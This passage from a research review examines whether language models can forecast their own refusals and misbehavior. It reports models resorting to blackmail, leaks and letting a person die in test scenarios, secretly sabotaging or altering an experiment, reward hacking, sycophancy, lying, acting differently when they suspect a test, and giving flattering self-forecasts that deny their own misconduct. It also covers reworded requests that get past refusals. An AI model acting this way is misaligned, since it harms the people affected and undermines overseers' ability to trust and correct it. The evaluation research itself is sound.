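The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.95) is 1.645 and *z*(0.05) is −1.645. The sensitivity *d′* measures discrimination, as AUROC does, but needs only yes-or-no predictions. The bias *c* is negative if the model tends to predict refusal and positive if it tends to predict an answer. A model with 95% hits and 5% false alarms has *d′* = 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 and *c* = 0.

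The equations *z*(*H*) = *d′*/2 − *c* and *z*(*F*) = −*d′*/2 − *c* give the hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F* from *d′* and *c*. The rates in the table come from this calculation.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.7% | 93.0% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 3.25 | 3.51 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| Bias *c* | +0.33 | −0.42 | +0.18 | −0.86 |
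| Implied hit rate | 90% | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| Implied false-alarm rate | 3% | 9% | 8% | 22% |

Llama has the same sensitivity as the model in the example, but a strong bias toward predicting refusal. It predicted nearly all of its actual refusals and also predicted refusal for many requests it then answered.

Llama's figures are not quite consistent. On requests that it consistently answered, its forecasts were right only 68.7% of the time, so it wrongly predicted refusal for about 31% of them. Such requests make up nearly everything it answered, so its overall false-alarm rate should be close to 31%, not 22%. Its overall accuracy of 80% also supports the higher rate. With 99% hits and 22% false alarms, that accuracy would mean that Llama refused only about 8% of requests, although a sixth were clearly harmful. With 31% false alarms, it would have refused about 37%. Sensitivity would then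 be about 3.0 and bias about −1.0, so Llama's forecasts would still distinguish refusals from answers well but lean even further toward predicting refusal.

Gondil describes a generational improvement within Claude from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose, but sensitivity, as calculated with the formulas, fell slightly. Sonnet 4.5 made fewer false alarms but missed more of its refusals, so the main change was that it predicted refusal less readily. Sonnet 4 missed only three refusals, so its sensitivity estimate is imprecise and the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

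For a developer who relies on refusals as a safeguard, the dangerous error is the false alarm, in which the model predicts it will refuse and then helps. False alarms made up 60 of Sonnet 4's 63 errors. Although its overall accuracy was 93%, Sonnet 4 answered roughly one in five of the requests it predicted it would refuse (60 of about 300).

### Where the forecasts failed

Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused in one or two of the three versions. Some of this drop was unavoidable for any forecaster that judged requests by content alone, because it would make the same prediction for all three versions and could be right about at most two of them (67%). GPT-5.2 scored about that well, at 66% and 69% on the two groups of requests. The Claude models scored 75% to 79%, so their forecasts partly accounted for the effect of wording.

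GPT-5.2 treated 75 of the 300 requests inconsistently, about twice as many as either Claude model. Its accuracy in each group implies that roughly three quarters of its 100 errors came from those 75 requests.

Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models are rarely undecided. But with three versions, the rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Finding requests on which a model is close to evenly split would take more repetitions. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took requests that a model had refused, left out the plainly harmful ones, and sent the rest to the same model four more times. Each model refused between 9 and 144 of these requests on some attempts but not on others.

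The reported fall in sensitivity is harder to interpret than the fall in accuracy. GPT-5.2's *d′* drops from 1.78 on consistently answered requests to 0.51 on requests it refused in one of three versions. But the first group contains no refusals. To avoid infinite values, Gondil adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of refusals, which gives a group without refusals a hit rate of 0.5/1, or 50%. Since *z*(0.5) is 0, the 1.78 reflects only a low false-alarm rate and does not measure how well the model tells refusals from answers.

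Weapons was the hardest topic for the Claude models, which were almost perfect on hate speech. Gondil says weapons was the hardest for every model, with accuracies of 85.6% to 91.9%, but GPT-5.2 scored lower than that on hate speech (82.2%) and fraud (84.4%). Each topic had only 90 versions per model, so 85.6% means 13 errors. Still, a weakness on weapons would be inconvenient for a developer running dangerous-capability evaluations. Gondil attributes it to the overlap between harmful questions about weapons and legitimate ones about history and chemistry.

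Confidence ratings were useful for only some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave the top rating of 5 to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. GPT-5.2 gave the top rating about as often, but 89.8% of those predictions were right, barely above its overall accuracy, and they included 80% of its errors. Llama was less accurate at the top rating (76.3%) than overall.

### What an outsider could have predicted

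Many of the requests were easy to forecast. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% for borderline requests and 57% for likely harmful ones, which match Sonnet 4's totals. Suppose that Sonnet 4 also answered all the safer requests and refused all the clearly harmful ones. Someone who predicted refusal for the two most harmful levels and an answer for everything else would then have been wrong about 65 times in 900, an accuracy of about 93%. Sonnet 4's forecasts of its own behavior were equally accurate.

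Sonnet 4's forecasts still contained information that this rule lacks. On likely harmful requests, they were right 79% of the time, compared with 57% for the rule. The model lost this advantage on borderline requests, where it was wrong 9% of the time and the rule was almost never wrong. The rule has an unfair advantage because it was chosen after the refusal rates were known, but predicting refusal for "likely harmful" requests is an unsurprising choice.

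In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) test models on questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. They correct for easy cases by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall frequency of each outcome. Sonnet 4 answered about 73% of Gondil's requests, so always predicting an answer would have scored 73%. Subtracting that lowers the score of Sonnet 4's forecasts from 93 to 20 points. On their own tasks, which draw partly on safety prompts, Zeng and colleagues found that current models had some skill but scored far below the maximum.

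Gondil's study lacks a stronger control, which would be to have another model predict the refusals. This is a serious omission because different models refuse many of the same prompts. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused 77% of those that Claude refused. Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 overlapped with other models by more than 80%. Self-knowledge could still help a model predict where its refusals differ from those of other models, but Blandfort and Pawar found that, for other kinds of behavior, asking a model about AI agents in general worked as well as asking it about itself.

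Real examples can also be more informative than a model's account of itself. In a side experiment, Jordan asked Claude Opus 5 to write questions that it would refuse, and 22.5% of them were usable. When a generator was given examples of refused and answered questions, 70% of the questions it wrote were usable.

A model may forecast refusal by judging how harmful a request is and assuming that it refuses harmful requests. Gondil encourages this by asking for a harm rating in the same reply. That rating was the strongest predictor of errors, though the correlation was modest (0.27). The assumption is often false. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), open-weight models recognized that something was wrong and gave guidance on it anyway 4% of the time for human trafficking and 79% of the time for surveillance.

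*What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small study of a medical model, found the same gap inside the model. It translated the model's internal processing into words as the model read each request. Safety concerns appeared for 11 of the 14 requests the model refused, but also for the six harmful requests it answered. They appeared for none of the 20 harmless requests. Signs of an explicit refusal mostly appeared only once the model began to write. The result is tentative because the study used so few requests, but if it holds more widely, a model could correctly recognize a request as dangerous and still have little basis for predicting its own response.

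### How the definition and the setting change the result

If only full refusals count, the models' ranking changes. GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's stays at about 80%. The Claude models also lose at least 15 percentage points. Llama usually refuses outright or complies, but the other models often decline one part of a request and help with another.

GPT-5.2 often gave such mixed responses. Its error rates imply that about 360 of its 900 responses counted as refusals, and at least 289 of these must have been partial to produce its 32-point fall. A partial refusal could contain a harmless alternative or most of what an attacker wanted, so a forecast used for a safety decision would have to specify what the model would withhold.

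Responses are also difficult to classify. Gondil checked the classifier on 100 examples and found full agreement on clearly safe requests, but acknowledges that boundary cases need formal human evaluation. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* that standard evaluations often score a clarifying question as a refusal, although the model may help once the user replies.

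Gupta and Tanwisuth cite Gondil's study and apply the same formulas to actual refusals, so *d′* measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. They varied the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it. Across 13 models, changing the prompt had a much larger and more consistent effect on bias than on sensitivity. Every model refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusing unsafe requests (average *c* of 0.30) than when it emphasized answering directly (0.55). At a sensitivity of 2.4, which is within the range they report, that difference would lower the share of unsafe requests refused from about 82% to 74%. The results for the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are based on only 28 to 30 requests each.

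A forecast made under one system prompt may therefore be wrong under another, and companies that build products on a model write their own system prompts. The wording of the forecasting question may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studied models' judgments about texts, found that bias depended on the prompt as well as the model. If the same is true of refusal forecasts, wording Gondil's question differently could change Llama's *c* of −0.86.

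Earlier conversation, which Gondil excluded by using fresh contexts, also affects refusals. Jordan had models refuse a large request before receiving a smaller version of it. The requests asked for a negative opinion about some kind of institution. Opus 5 complied with the smaller request 29.3% of the time when it came first and 65.8% when it followed the refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. A forecast for the isolated request would have underestimated Opus 5's compliance after a refusal and overestimated Gemini 3.1 Pro's. No model became significantly more compliant when Jordan repeated the experiment with refused requests from public benchmarks, so the technique is not a general way around refusals.

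### General rules and disguised requests

Asking a model about 300 requests is laborious, so a developer might prefer to ask for its general policy. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested this approach with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model o4-mini. For each of 45 categories of harm, each model stated when it refuses, what exceptions it makes and whether phrasing matters. Mittal then sent the model requests in that category and compared its responses with its stated rule.

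Agreement ranged from 24.5% for Llama to 80.0% for o4-mini. In most mismatches, a model's stated rule was to refuse without exception, but it complied. For example, DeepSeek stated an absolute rule against religious proselytizing but wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. For 13 categories, o4-mini gave no testable rule, and in at least one of these it refused to discuss its policy.

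The agreement score is a poor measure of self-knowledge, though. Under Mittal's scoring, every type of rule predicts refusal on the main set of harmful requests, so a model that refuses more often scores higher regardless of what it knows about itself. The scoring also counts blocks by the hosting company's content filter as the model's refusals. Still, the lower scores show that a model's claim that it always refuses is weak evidence of how it will respond.

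Mittal's more important result for safety is that models refused harmful requests less often when the wording changed. Across thousands of variations, including misspellings, dialect and translations, refusal rates fell from 67% to 23% for GPT-4.1, from 66% to 14% for DeepSeek, from 56% to 19% for Llama and from 94% to 75% for o4-mini. The classifier searched for set phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have counted some refusals in other languages as compliance. Even so, a forecast for a plainly worded request is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a disguised version. Gondil's paraphrases do not test this, since they were meant to check consistency, not to get past a refusal.

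A developer could ask for a forecast on each disguised version of a harmful request, but would first have to think of the disguises an attacker might use. Once the developer has written a disguised request, sending it to the model takes about as much effort as asking for a forecast. Even a perfect forecast of refusal would not show what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal.

Gondil proposes a more modest use in deployed products, where a model would pass a request to a person when it has low confidence in its prediction of how it will respond. This could work for Sonnet 4.5 because its less confident predictions were right only about 80% of the time. It would still miss requests that the model answers after confidently predicting a refusal.

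## Forecasting behavior under pressure

A refusal is a response to one request, but an agent that works for hours with email, files and other tools also faces choices that no user has raised, such as whether to break a rule when it can't finish its task otherwise. Developers study these choices in costly simulations, so a model that could forecast its own choices would save more work than one that could forecast its refusals.

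Anthropic published a set of these simulations in 2025. In one, a model plays Alex, an email agent at a fictional company, and learns from the company's messages that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace it. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement. In some versions they also gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. Other scenarios let the model leak confidential documents, or cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die.

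Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80% when they faced both the threat of replacement and a conflicting goal. Under the threat of replacement alone, Opus 4 still did so in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1's rate fell to about zero. No model tried blackmail when neither was present. Simply guessing that more pressure leads to more blackmail would rank the versions of the scenario fairly well for both models. Predicting that the threat alone would be enough for Opus 4 but not for GPT-4.1 requires knowledge of the particular model. Blandfort and Pawar designed their study to find out whether self-forecasts reflect such knowledge.

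### Nine evaluations and twelve model entries

The study covers nine evaluations. Each one measures how often a model shows a behavior in each of several conditions, such as academic subjects or kinds of threat.

| Evaluation | What the rate measures | What differs between conditions | Conditions in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | correct answers a model gives up when a user disagrees | academic subject | 23 |
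| Capability | questions a model answers correctly | academic subject | 23 |
| Reward hacking | choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points | academic subject | 23 |
| DiscrimEval | gap in favorable decisions between demographic groups | kind of decision and group | 33 |
| PropensityBench | use of a forbidden tool under pressure | task | 10 |
| MASK | lies under pressure | topic and style of pressure | 9 |
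| τ² policy | changes to airline bookings that company policy forbids | task | 7 |
| τ² transfer | handing a customer over to a human | task | 7 |
| Agentic misalignment | blackmail, leaks or letting a person die | goal and threat | 24 |

The first three use questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models covering 57 academic subjects. Capability serves as a comparison, since answering correctly does not depend on a model's values.

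Safety-trained models rarely choose a harmful option without pressure, so *PropensityBench* (2025) puts them under pressure. The agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one that works equally well, and the pressure to use the forbidden one grows during the task. To distinguish lies from mistakes, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model asserts under pressure with its answers when asked about the same statement three times without pressure.

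Blandfort and Pawar tested six small and mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each leading model with reasoning off and with low reasoning, which makes twelve entries in total.

### How the scoring works

In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model answers 20 MMLU questions in a subject. After each answer, a user insists that a different option is right. The measured rate for the subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons.

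For a self-report, the model reads a description of this situation and estimates how many times in 100 such cases it would change its answer. Llama 3.3 70B estimated 0 for every subject. In a version that gives the model more information, it receives the exact questions and the user's objections, and forecasts its response to each one. The researchers average these forecasts for each subject. They calculate the cross-model mean without querying Llama, by averaging the other models' measured rates for the subject.

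They then compare forecasts with measured rates across subjects. Let *pᵢ* be the forecast for subject *i* and *yᵢ* the measured rate, with averages *p̄* and *ȳ*. The correlation is

*r* = Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²].

The correlation is 1 if the forecasts rise in a straight line with the rates, and about 0 if they are unrelated. It doesn't depend on the level of the forecasts, so a model that put every rate 30 points too low could still score 1. Blandfort and Pawar measure errors of level separately, as the average of *pᵢ* − *yᵢ*. A constant forecast like Llama's has no defined correlation, and they count it as 0. With the exact questions, Llama's self-forecasts had a correlation of +0.20 with its behavior, and the cross-model mean was +0.37.

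Even perfect forecasts would have a correlation below 1 with the measured rates, because 20 questions give a rough estimate of a rate. If a model's true rate is 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. Suppose the true rates differ between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points. About half of the variance in the measured rates is then noise, and a forecaster who knew every true rate would reach a correlation of about √0.5, or 0.71. Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the noise ceiling. They estimated it for each model on each evaluation by simulating repeat measurements, and excluded the model-evaluation pairs where it fell below 0.71.

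With fifteen prediction methods and several wordings for many of them, some would look good by luck. The researchers therefore chose the wordings using some of the conditions, wrote down what they expected, and then scored the remaining conditions once. For sycophancy, they used 34 subjects to choose the wordings and 23 to test them. They did not use agentic misalignment to choose wordings. Of thirteen expectations, nine held as written, one held in part and three failed.

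### How well the forecasts tracked behavior

The table gives the average correlations on the test set.

| Forecast | Correlation with measured behavior |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | +0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| The model about itself, with its own measured record | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, with the same record | +0.28 |
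| The model about itself, with the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, with the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test items | +0.35 |
| Cross-model mean | +0.53 |

Self-forecasts made only from a description were almost worthless, but they are the only kind a developer could use for a situation nobody has built a test for. Forecasts made from the exact test items did better, but in the median case they reached only 27% of the noise ceiling, compared with 69% for the cross-model mean. They also require someone to write the test first, so they save the work of running it but not of building it.

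The self-reports were poor partly because models often gave the same answer in every condition. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of self-reports were exactly 0. Models did better (+0.22) when they only had to pick which of two situations they would be more likely to misbehave in, perhaps because they could do so without reporting a nonzero rate of misbehavior.

Neither random variation in the answers nor unfamiliarity with the evaluation explained the weak results. The self-reports were stable when the researchers repeated the questions, and they did not improve when the researchers explained how the evaluation worked without showing the items.

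### What each control rules out

The gain from +0.04 to +0.19 with a record came from information in the record rather than from a model recognizing itself in its past behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 benefited more from the same records, but it may read such records better than the six smaller models do. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also had each smaller model read its own record and those of the other five. The forecasts correlated with behavior at +0.24 when a model read its own record and at +0.25 when it read another's, so having produced the behavior gave a model no advantage in interpreting it.

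The main control for the exact items is the generic-agent question. A model with self-knowledge should do better when the question is about itself, but the models did worse by 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03). The data are therefore still consistent with a small advantage of up to about 0.03.

Other models' answers about themselves did even better as a substitute (+0.35), but part of their lead may come from averaging, which partly cancels the errors of individual forecasters. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at +0.27 with that model's own behavior and at +0.25 with the behavior of other models. If the answers drew on self-knowledge, the first correlation should be clearly higher than the second.

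This comparison also addresses the objection that a model given the generic-agent question might work out its own response to the test item and report that. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this on the capability evaluation. When a model forecast how another named model would do, its answers fitted its own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). If this happened everywhere, the generic-agent question would match the self-question because both drew on self-knowledge. But then the answers should fit the answering model much better than other models, and on the test set they fitted it only slightly better.

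The two questions also differ in format. A model may answer "How often would you" with a statement of policy, but answer a question about 100 agents with an estimate of frequency. The researchers therefore tried versions that changed only the subject of the final question or only the wording around it. When the prompt included the exact items, every version scored between +0.32 and +0.38 on the development conditions. When it gave a third-person description instead, the self-question scored +0.07 and the generic question +0.06.

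The answers did change depending on whether the question was about the model itself or agents in general. When only one of the two answers was 0, it was usually the one about the model itself. To test whether such differences reflected self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar compared two gaps. The first is a model's forecast for itself minus its forecast for agents in general. The second is its measured rate minus the cross-model mean. If models have this self-knowledge, one that expects to cave in more than other agents on law questions should actually cave in more than other models on them. Across four versions, the correlation between the two gaps ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and none of these values could be distinguished from zero.

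### Where there was something to know

Self-knowledge can show up only where models differ. If every model finds the same subjects hard, the cross-model mean already predicts a new model's results, and nothing specific to the model is left to forecast. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share that is left as

1 − (*r* / *c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the cross-model mean, and *c* is the noise ceiling. On capability, *r* averaged 0.83. With an assumed ceiling of 0.85, the share would be 1 − (0.83 / 0.85)², or about 0.05.

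The estimated share is about 0.04 for capability and 0.10 for reward hacking, so failing to find self-knowledge on these two evaluations is only weak evidence that models lack it. The share is 0.62 for PropensityBench, 0.69 for τ² transfer, 0.76 for DiscrimEval and about 0.97 for τ² policy. These figures are upper limits, because models may be unable to report some of the stable differences between them. The figures also depend on which models are compared.

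τ² policy would seem to be the best place to look for self-knowledge, since the cross-model mean was useless there (−0.09). Self-forecasts with the exact items reached +0.11, but the test set had only seven conditions, and the model saw only the opening of a long conversation with a customer. The weak result could come from the difficulty of forecasting such a conversation. DiscrimEval is a better test. It has 33 conditions, the model sees everything that defines them, and models differ a great deal. The self-question and the generic-agent question both scored +0.26.

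Blandfort and Pawar found that self-forecasts with the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with behavior after they removed what the cross-model mean explains. Most of this correlation came from DiscrimEval (+0.15) and sycophancy (+0.21). It could reflect some self-knowledge, or it could reflect features of the items that affect most AI models but that this group's average did not capture. The second explanation seems more likely, because the generic-agent question did as well on DiscrimEval and slightly better on sycophancy (+0.43, against +0.37 for self-forecasts).

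The cross-model mean is a demanding comparison, but it requires other models' results on the same conditions, so someone must already have run the test many times. Its errors averaged only −1 percentage point, but this is nearly guaranteed, because when each model is predicted in turn, the errors for models above the average cancel those for models below it. For a single model in a single condition, the typical error was 18 points, compared with 25 for self-reports. The errors would be larger for a new model that behaves unlike earlier ones.

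### Running an imitation of the test

A developer could also replace a full test with a quick imitation. For each condition, Blandfort and Pawar had another model write 25 short scenarios from the description, then ran the tested model on each scenario twice. This took more work than any method of asking the model to forecast its own behavior, yet the results correlated at only +0.14 with behavior in the real evaluation. They were also 11 points too low on average, so the imitations put less pressure on the models than the real evaluation did.

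Agentic misalignment was the exception, with the imitations reaching a correlation of +0.56, the best result of any method. When the scenario writer also saw the original test materials, the correlation fell to +0.27. The new scenarios copied the look of an email inbox but rarely recreated the dilemma. In imitations of the scenario with the trapped executive, models behaved well almost every time, although some had let him die in up to 85% of runs of the original. A developer can't tell from how an imitation looks whether it will produce the same behavior as the original.

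### The flattering bias

Models consistently gave more favorable forecasts for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they forecast a rate 15 points lower for themselves when they read a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On capability, where a high rate is favorable, they rated themselves 7 points higher, so they were not just giving low numbers whenever a question was about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison after seeing the test results. Beforehand, they had predicted only that self-reports would be too low, which was true in all eight evaluations the prediction covered.

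The average errors from a description show how far the bias explains the mistakes. Negative numbers mean that the forecasts were too low.

| Evaluation | Forecasts about itself | Forecasts about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| PropensityBench | −42 points | −35 points |
| MASK | −34 points | −19 points |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 points | −17 points |
| τ² policy | −12 points | −5 points |
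| Sycophancy | −8 points | +5 points |
| Reward hacking | −2 points | +31 points |

On PropensityBench, every model forecast that it would use the forbidden tool 0% of the time, so an error of −42 points means that the models in this comparison used it about 42% of the time. Most of that error was not specific to self-forecasts. The models' forecasts for agents in general were nearly as wrong, so a developer who used those instead would remove only a small part of the error here.

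The comparison leaves out the three entries that never used the tool in any test condition (GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning). A forecast of 0 was correct for them, and including them would reduce the average error to about −32 points. Every model's forecast was "I would never," which was right for some and badly wrong for others, so the forecasts did not help distinguish between them.

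A less flattering forecast can also be less accurate. For reward hacking, models' forecasts about themselves were almost right on average, but their forecasts about agents in general were 31 points too high. Over all nine evaluations, the generic-agent question had a smaller average error than the self-report (−7 against −19 points), but only because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Ignoring direction, its typical error was slightly larger, at 27 points against 25. For a developer, the generic-agent question is less likely to miss a danger but raises more false alarms.

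More explicit questions made some of the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast of its own reward-hacking rate fell from 75% to 0% when the question made clear that the behavior was picking a wrong answer for points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's forecast fell from 44% to 8%. The more precise wording improved capability forecasts a little, but on misconduct it seems mainly to have helped the models recognize which answer would look bad.

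### Larger models and reasoning

Blandfort and Pawar did not detect better self-knowledge in leading models than in smaller ones. They compared the two groups only on sycophancy, capability, reward hacking and DiscrimEval, because some leading models behaved almost the same way in every condition of the agentic evaluations. The leading models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. With the exact items, leading models scored +0.36 and smaller ones +0.32.

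The interval is too wide to rule out a useful improvement. Across all twelve entries, accuracy on MMLU questions had a correlation of +0.48 with self-report quality, which could be chance (*p* ≈ 0.12). Three models appear twice, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from twelve different models. A larger group of models might show a real trend.

Turning on reasoning did improve GPT-5.5's and DeepSeek V4 Pro's forecasts of their own behavior from the exact items, but it helped at least as much when the question was about agents in general. The study used only low levels of reasoning, so it doesn't show how well a model could forecast if it spent a long time working through each item, though doing so would come close to running the test.

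### Training a model on its own record

Most training does not reward a model for learning its own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models theirs: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They used Anthropic's yes-or-no questions about a model's own behavior. For each of 151 categories, they measured how much more likely a model is to report a behavior when doing so means answering "yes" instead of "no". This gap is useful because it varies much more between models than their overall rates of agreement do.

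Each training example showed a model several questions and asked how many of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes". The correct response was the model's own measured rate. The researchers then tested the models on 40 categories left out of training.

| | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of forecasts with behavior, before training | +0.46 | +0.76 | +0.76 | −0.17 |
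| Forecasts after training, compared with new behavior | +0.93 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.72 |
| Forecasts after training, compared with old behavior | +0.74 | +0.94 | +0.95 | +0.71 |
| Average change in the gap | 27 points | 5 points | 12 points | 4 points |

All four models became better at forecasting the gap. But the training also changed the gap, most of all in Llama, so the training records were then out of date. A second round of training on new records could change the behavior again, and the process would settle only if the changes became smaller each time. The study included only one round, so it doesn't show whether the changes would shrink.

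Blandfort and Pawar say the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but their figures fit that description better for Qwen. Qwen's forecasts matched its old behavior more closely than its new behavior, while Llama's matched its new behavior more closely. Blandfort and Pawar also suggest that forecasts match the old behavior best in models that change least, but DeepSeek changed least and its forecasts had the weakest match. With four models, the study can show that training changes the behavior being forecast, but not what determines how much the forecasts change with it.

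In either case, a developer would have to measure the behavior again after training to know whether the forecasts were still right.

The skill hardly carried over to other evaluations. Gemma's self-reports on DiscrimEval improved by 0.41, but the cross-model mean also became 0.12 better at predicting Gemma, because training had made Gemma's behavior more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. By the same calculation, the other three models gained between 0.07 and 0.14. Self-reports on capability and sycophancy did not improve consistently.

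Blandfort and Pawar also tried a method from Binder and colleagues (2025), which trains a model to predict features of its next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy at this task on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its internal processing may already contain information about its next response, which training can teach it to report. Processing one prompt would not give the model similar information about how often it does something across many situations. They did not test this explanation by examining the models' internal processing.

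### Models that never misbehave in the test

The safest models are the hardest to study this way. The researchers had to exclude nine combinations of model and evaluation because the model never misbehaved in any test condition, which left no variation to predict. These included both Claude Sonnet 5 entries, both GPT-5.5 entries and GPT-5.4 nano on agentic misalignment.

Claude Sonnet 5's result fits a wider change in Claude models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation, with no blackmail. A self-forecast of 0% would be correct for these models on this evaluation, but a developer would learn little from it because it might be wrong in a new scenario.

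In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), an agent at a fictional AI laboratory has to run an experiment to which it has objected. GPT-5.5, which never misbehaved in Blandfort and Pawar's agentic misalignment tests, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 7 of 20 runs, although it told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20. The researchers searched for situations in which models fail, so these rates don't estimate how often models would do this in ordinary use. But they show that a model that never misbehaves in one set of scenarios can misbehave in another.

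Training can also bring a model's measured misconduct to zero without making it behave well in other situations. In the longer technical report on Anthropic's work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that training on scenarios similar to the test reduced the measured misconduct but did not improve behavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had some of this training and almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. If a model learned to forecast its behavior from its results on the familiar scenarios, its forecasts would also miss the misbehavior in unfamiliar ones.

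### Awareness of being tested

A self-forecast can also look wrong because a model behaves differently in a test than in real use. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in an evaluation or in real use before it acted. In 500 runs of the blackmail scenario, it concluded that the situation was real about a fifth of the time. It tried blackmail in 55.1% of those runs, compared with 6.5% of the runs in which it concluded that it was in an evaluation. The reasoning that a model writes down may not be what drives its behavior, so the belief may not have caused the difference.

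Suppose this model had forecast a blackmail rate of 50%. The forecast would have been close for situations it classified as real and far too high for those it classified as tests. An evaluator who saw only the test results would have recorded a large error and perhaps concluded that the model exaggerated the danger. Blandfort and Pawar's controls cannot detect this problem, so some of the perfect scores in their study may mean that a model recognized the test.

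A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better, so a developer couldn't simply adjust for that suspicion. In Lynch and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs. It committed secret sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

### Ignorance or concealment

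When a model predicts that it would never use a forbidden tool and then uses it, it may be unable to predict its own behavior, or it may be concealing what it predicts. Blandfort and Pawar tried to distinguish these explanations by making misconduct easier to admit. In one attempt, they used a survey technique for embarrassing questions, in which the model reports only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in. It does the same for a list that adds the sensitive behavior, and the difference between the two counts gives the rate for that behavior. Over four evaluations, these rates had no correlation with the model's actual behavior (0.00, with an interval from −0.09 to +0.10). Promises of anonymity did not help either.

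One change of wording stopped Llama 4 Maverick from denying that it would use the forbidden tools in PropensityBench. The researchers asked in slang and remarked that models do this all the time. Maverick's forecasts then had a correlation of +0.47 with its behavior on the development conditions. The same wording failed with the other models the researchers tried. Maverick may have previously withheld knowledge about itself, or it may have withheld general knowledge about AI agents, which models do express on this evaluation when the question is not about them.

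The failures with the other models don't show whether those models lacked information about their own rates or withheld it. A model that had the information but always gave the same false answer would produce the same data as one that lacked it. The difference would matter to a developer because showing a model its measured record could help only if the model lacked the information.

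## Whether better questions or training improve self-forecasts

When Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would misbehave, most answers were 0. Other researchers got better results when they asked about more specific behavior or trained models on records of their own answers.

### Asking about intentions instead of personality

Researchers often give models personality questionnaires designed for people, most often the Big Five, which measures broad traits such as conscientiousness. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that even in people these traits rarely correlate with a specific behavior at more than about 0.20. They compared the Big Five with a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people act on intentions shaped by their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and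 their sense of control. A researcher using the Big Five might ask a model whether it sees itself as cautious. The intention questionnaire instead covers whether it intends to flip cards carefully when making risky decisions in a specific card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models both questionnaires and four tasks. A card game measured risk-taking, and a test modeled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments measured sycophancy. An honesty test measured how reliably a model stated its confidence, and an implicit association test tested for stereotyped associations.

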